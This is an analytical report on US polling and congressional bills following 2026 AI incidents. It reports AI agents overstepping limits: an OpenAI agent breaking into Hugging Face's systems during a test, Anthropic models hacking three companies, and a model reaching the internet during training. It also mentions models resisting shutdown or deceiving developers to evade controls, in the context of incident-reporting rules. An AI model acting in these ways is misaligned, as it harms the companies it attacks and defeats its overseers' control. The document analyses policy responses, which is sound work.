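In a January Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast, and AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. These polls don't establish that alarm rose in the spring and fell after the Hugging Face attack, because the three organisations asked different questions of different samples, which may account for all of the variation.

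The table includes only questions that pollsters repeated.

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, 22–28 June 2026 | None of them |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | None of them |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | None of them |
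| Technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, published September 2026 | Probably July |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | September warnings |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | July and September |

The last row covers both sets of events and shows almost no change. Its figures may not cover exactly the same population, since the October figure is for voters and the August 2025 poll interviewed 4,446 adults (Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Even so, a large shift would probably have shown up.

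The row above it shows a rise of three points. The September poll has a margin of error of three points, so if August's sample was about the same size, the change would have to exceed about four points to be distinguishable from chance. A small real increase is still quite possible, because the 39% was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. OpenAI's second pause became public a few days after the interviews ended, so these two polls cannot show its effect.

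The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests a faster change than Reuters/Ipsos found. The article covers an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Worry may have intensified among people who were already worried, which a question about whether AI "could" get out of control would miss.

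In a longer series from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Searches and hashtags lose most of their volume within days, but this shift in opinion has lasted three years. People apparently formed a view of AI once and kept it, so fewer of them would still be undecided if a leak occurred.

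### Did the incidents or jobs and data centres do the work?

The incidents may have changed few minds but made people care more about a view they already held. The first half of that reading fits the table. Attention did rise, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos in September that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, but people who follow a story may not vote on it. The autumn rankings can't show whether AI became more important to voters, because there are no earlier rankings to compare them with. Pew's comparison with 2022 covers issues such as abortion and immigration but not AI. Gallup's open question is a better test because its June result came before the attack. If the share naming technology rose from under 0.5% to even 3% or 4% by the end of the year, that would be good evidence that people cared more.

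The other reading is that worries about jobs and data centres caused most of the rise in alarm. The largest increases in the table came before July, and the biggest was about jobs. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports those Quinnipiac results, from phone interviews with 1,397 adults in mid-March, when 65% already opposed a data centre in their community. Another survey also found 65% opposed in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The two surveys may not have worded the question identically, but opposition was widespread before any AI agent broke into another company's systems.

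Fear for jobs has also kept growing, though less steadily. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports a seven-point rise in this fear among workers. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and by 13 points among adults under 30. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) also link young people's growing concern to jobs. But YouGov (2026) found that the share who expected fewer jobs, 63%, did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026.

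People's explanations suggest that their opposition to data centres has little to do with fear of dangerous AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers behind the August survey, reports that 28% of 1,000 respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A vote against a data centre is therefore poor evidence of support for a pause in AI training.

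Fears about AI overlap. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, and that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres. Both findings are correlations, and a general dislike of technology companies could explain them equally well. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% rated the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk, compared with 65% for job losses. OpenAI's agents had carried out hacking in July, but without an earlier result for the same question, nobody can say how many people already held that view before then.

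On balance, the second reading explains more, because jobs and data centres account for most of the measured rise in hostility and probably for most of AI's weight in the election. The incidents may have added to both, and they gave people who already distrusted the companies a new reason for their distrust. If this is right, much of the public pressure would last after any single leak was forgotten, but a good deal of it would push legislators to act on electricity prices and employment.

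### What an experiment could add

Repeated polls can't separate the effect of an incident from everything else that happened in the same months. To isolate that effect, researchers can run an experiment in which they show a news story to randomly chosen participants and compare their answers with those of people who read something else.

The closest published work tested the effect of headlines about AI risk rather than a leak. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw ones about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least briefly, without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias or job losses, which remained much greater.

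An experiment like this measures people's first reactions to a headline they were made to read. After a real leak, many people would never see the story, and those who did would also hear the company deny it. To learn how long the effect lasts, researchers would have to question the same participants again after a week, a month and perhaps six months. They could also ask participants to name the country's most important problem before mentioning AI, since people who have just read about a deceptive machine will almost certainly remember it when they answer.

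## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

By 4 December 2026, twenty weeks after Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems, Congress had enacted no law on the safety of advanced AI. Members had announced at least ten bills, and the leading ones had become stricter. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and voters had given Democrats control of both chambers starting in January.

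### Proposals that were ready before July

Washington had started to worry about AI danger before the breach. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the start of this worry to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. On 2 June the president signed an order asking developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

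Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the same month Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to resist shutdown, within seven days. Two AI safety groups already supported it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

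Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing models before release, and Obernolte and Trahan announced the FRONTIER Act, taken from their June draft. They formally introduced it on 23 July, the same day Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

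The breach does not account for all three bills. Obernolte and Trahan had published most of their ideas six weeks earlier, and Warner probably took more than a day to write his testing framework. The kill switch bill is the most likely of the three to have been a response to the breach.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes one result, a bill that would direct a federal testing centre to track how far AI systems can improve themselves.

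### The September alarm and the recess

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace of development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei.

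Members of Congress responded quickly. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on a bill the two had introduced a year earlier. It would create a mandatory testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Adam Schiff, a California senator, wondered whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and said he was working on more proposals (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

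Lawmakers had almost no time to act, because the House was due to leave that week for a recess lasting until after the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) reports that he signalled the House would not act before the break. President Trump dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. His version left control of the switch to the companies. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that a broader bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

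On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and no court can enforce it.

### Leaks and disclosures

Four of the eight revelations in the table came from companies themselves, counting Hugging Face, which was the victim of the incident it reported. Only one of the other four was certainly a leak.

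| Date | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Disclosure by the victim |
| 21 July | The agent was OpenAI's | Company disclosure |
| Late July | The agent had also compromised a customer of another firm, Modal | Reuters report |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had hacked three companies | Company disclosure |
| September | Employees feared their own products | Public statements by insiders |
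| Late September | An OpenAI model had reached the internet during training | Company disclosure |
| 16 October | Anthropic was circulating a draft AI bill | Leak to Politico |
| 29 October | Intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive | New York Times report, probably from a leak |

None of these matches the leak in *AI 2027*, where an insider gives a newspaper the company's own evidence that a system is dangerous. Coxon gave his opinion, which did not require secret documents. The October leak exposed a company's lobbying. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

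People may therefore be angrier after a true leak than they were in 2026. OpenAI announced stronger protections for future tests along with its admission, which a company exposed by a whistleblower would have had less chance to do. But OpenAI did not fully control the timing, because Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier.

### What the main bills would do

The bills changed after the election. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. By 4 December SAFE had a discussion draft, and Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call SAFE and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far.

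| Bill | Who is covered | Who could order a halt | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Lieu opposes any federal ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | Commerce Secretary | Civil or criminal, in the July version | July version barred new state duties, November version keeps stricter laws |
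| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Commerce Secretary | Civil, plus liability for harm to third parties | Stricter laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Commerce Department | No release without approval | Stricter laws stand |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test and used an unreleased model. The bill would also leave CISA to work out which companies, models and incidents are covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA missed its deadline for the reporting rules that followed the SolarWinds hack.

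The original FRONTIER Act would have come closer. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, with no exception for tests. It also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if they happen outside a designed evaluation. The fictional Agent-4 memo might not meet that condition, because much of its evidence came from tests and probes inside the company.

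To halt a company's work under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Nobody has reported damage on that scale at Hugging Face. The Secretary could act before a risk caused such harm, but a company could argue in court that circumstantial evidence did not show the risk was imminent.

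SAFE would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and a federal testing centre could limit how fast developers made them more capable. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations for testing, and FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

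The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after SAFE became law, but most of its other rules would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it in June 2027, developers would not have to follow those rules until December 2028. In a crisis before then, the emergency power would matter much more than the rest of the bill.

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the only prominent bill that would pause advanced AI development across the industry. The pause would last until a new federal agency had safety rules in place, and the bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison, and that regulators would struggle to define superintelligence in an enforceable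 way. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November. It included risk assessments before training and a government power to block unsafe models, but he still rejected a pause. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The strongest bills with much support would let officials stop a particular model or developer. FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR would not stop all frontier training without a further decision by officials.

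### Chips and data centres take up the December agenda

The AI provisions with the best chance of becoming law in December were controls on chip exports, which had little to do with rogue systems. After the Nvidia scandal, members of both parties wanted to add such controls to the defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that members were circulating text from four bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. None of the four was a safety bill like FRONTIER or SAFE. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding restrictions, but Congress had not finished the defence bill by 4 December.

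Supporters of a safety bill can take some hope from the previous year's defence act, which included provisions on AI. But these provisions dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). A rule on what private companies may train would be a much bigger addition.

Nvidia also took up a good deal of Congress's time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. In the first week of December he faced angry questions from both parties in House and Senate hearings, and committees were already planning more hearings. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's argument that a legislature can deal with only so many problems at once. The scandal kept AI companies in the news, but legislators spent the hearings on espionage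 and smuggled chips.

Measures on data centres attracted even broader support. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring list other bills that would make data centres disclose their energy and water use or pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Voters can see these costs on their monthly electricity bills, and legislators can vote for the measures without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control.

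### State laws before and after July

States had begun passing and proposing AI laws before the Hugging Face breach, so these efforts cannot be credited to it. In June Obernolte and Trahan named California, New York and Illinois as states where laws or proposals on advanced AI were already under way (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). New York had finished its main law by April, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June draft would also have overridden a narrower California law on summaries of training data and part of another on labelling AI content.

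The federal response in July threatened these laws. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state rules on how developers build models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with the broader ten-year moratorium that the Senate had rejected, but Bullock thought the override was so sweeping that an otherwise good bill would do more harm than good. When FRONTIER followed, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the bill's "uniform national standard" as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers, which is an important omission if the next revelation is to come from inside a company.

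The clearest action outside Washington after July came in November, when voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Democrats also flipped six governorships, giving them 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Most state legislatures convene in January, so any AI laws that follow from these results will come in 2027. New laws in several large states could pressure Congress to act, because companies facing many different state rules have more reason to accept a single federal law.

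### Votes, committees and time

Democrats will need four Republican votes to end debate in the new Senate. By mid-September four Republicans, Hawley, Kennedy, John Thune and Ted Cruz, had each backed some proposal on AI safety, but not all the same one. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, while Kennedy wants companies to control their own switch. A Republican who favours some kind of AI law may still vote to block a strict licensing bill.

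An override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, which looks much less likely for a safety law. The permits and data-centre bill won 73 Senate votes, so a two-thirds majority is possible on a subject related to AI, but that bill had other attractions and the vote only allowed the Senate to start amending it. Of the three Commerce Department bills, only SAFE had a Republican sponsor by early December. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, though the two were still talking. Trahan's revisions made the bill more acceptable to supporters of strong state laws but may have made it harder to pass.

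Committees are another obstacle. The June draft covered enough subjects to go to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved most of the package in July, but nothing had reached the House floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the kill switch bill to the Homeland Security Committee. A November bill that would require the National Security Agency to review models before release went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

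A special committee could put this work in one place. Lieu proposed one privately to Democratic leaders, and he will have more influence in January as the fourth-ranking House Democrat. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the party leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he supported the idea. A new committee would take time to set up, and the chairs of existing committees have reason to resist it.

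Any bill not passed by 3 January will lapse. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a combined bill that could reach the floor in December. Lieu still wanted his kill switch bill passed before the deadline. Democrats may not mind waiting, since they will control the committees next year, but they will also have less reason then to settle for a bill that Republicans can support.

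### The accord and the case against a statute

Trump appears to oppose binding law rather than all restraint. His administration forced Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June. After signing the accord, it created a "Super Intelligence Force", which told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

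One argument for relying on such measures is speed. The audit deadline falls three months after the accord's signing, while most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months. Officials can also revise an agreement when a new model makes its terms useless, whereas Congress would have to pass another bill. A badly drafted statute could last for years, and the AI Kill Switch Act suggests how easily one could be written, since its definitions may not cover the incident that prompted it.

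Trump and Johnson also stress growth and competition. Trump has said that AI and data centres will do more for the economy than oil, and that China will do nothing to hold AI back. If he is right about China, a law that slowed only American companies could lose the United States its lead without making the world safer, a problem similar to the one in Tan's model. Trump is also suspicious of company leaders who ask for regulation. Anthropic's leaked bill gives that suspicion some support, because a company that publicly asks for regulation can privately propose rules that suit it.

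But under the accord, the public is asked to trust the same companies whose tests went wrong in July. They face no fine if they ignore an auditor, and a president can lose interest or make exceptions. The June suspension also showed that when officials act without a statute, a company can be left unsure what they object to. A law could protect developers too, by setting out what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

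Competition with China does not rule out every bill. Requiring developers to report incidents within days or keep the ability to shut down a model should burden them far less than a pause would. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described SAFE's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Trump's argument is much stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill than against reporting rules.

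The accord may still weaken demand for a law. Legislators who don't want to vote on one can say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Britain's voluntary scheme after thalidomide may have had a similar effect. But if a company misses the December deadline, supporters of a law will have a simple example of why promises are not enough.

### Did the window close in September?

Everett and Gold wrote that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", and they were right about that. The House left, the election came, and no safety statute followed. Later events give some support to the broader claim that the opportunity had passed. The bills were about to lapse, chip exports had taken the most promising place on the legislative calendar, and the accord gave reluctant members a reason to wait. Luca and colleagues found a similar pattern after mass shootings,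 when legislators introduced many more bills but seldom tightened the law.

On the opposite reading, the window stayed open or soon reopened. In mid-October Hashim thought it still felt "wide open". More than two dozen House members from both parties then joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly when systems fail. The clearest change was in how the bills treated state laws. In July the main House bill would have limited them, and the Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them, but by December none of the three leading bills would displace stricter state laws. If attention had faded after September, companies should have found it easier to weaken the bills.

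The election probably explains more of that change than the incidents do. Trahan no longer needed a Republican majority's permission to bring a bill to committee, and Democrats had promised voters a tougher approach. But the new majority could also cite the incidents. Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents" when he released the SAFE outline, and Jacobs complained that companies' models were hacking other companies' systems. DeLeo and colleagues' view that windows open after several similar events fits this better than the idea of one decisive shock.

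Herweg's distinction between agenda and decision windows reconciles most of the evidence. AI danger had reached the agenda by June and was still there in December, but the decision window had not opened. July and September brought alarm and draft bills, but no deadline forced a vote. November brought new committee chairs, but Trump can still veto a bill in January.

Kingdon's theory fits the contents of the bills, many of which came from earlier drafts. Birkland's helps explain why the breach itself had limited effect, since its known victims were a few technology companies rather than a large group of voters. Downs's cycle is harder to judge after only twenty weeks. Attention may have been about to fade in early December, or each new incident may have been renewing it.
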